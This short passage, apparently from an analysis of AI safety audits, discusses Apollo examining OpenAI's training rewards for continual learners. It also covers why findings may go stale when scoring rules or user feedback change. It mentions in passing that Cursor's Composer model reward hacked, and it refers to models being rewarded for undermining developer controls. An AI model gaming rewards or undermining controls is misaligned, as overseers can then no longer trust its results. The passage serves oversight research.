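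Apollo will examine OpenAI's training data and interventions as well as its checkpoints. One claim it will assess is that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' controls. For a continual learner, evidence about the rewards could remain useful after many updates, whereas a test result applies to only one checkpoint. But the assessors would have to re-examine the rewards whenever the operator changed the scoring rule, as Cursor did after discovering Composer's reward hacks. New feedback could also invalidate their findings, because users can change which behaviour earns a reward even if the scoring rule stays the same.
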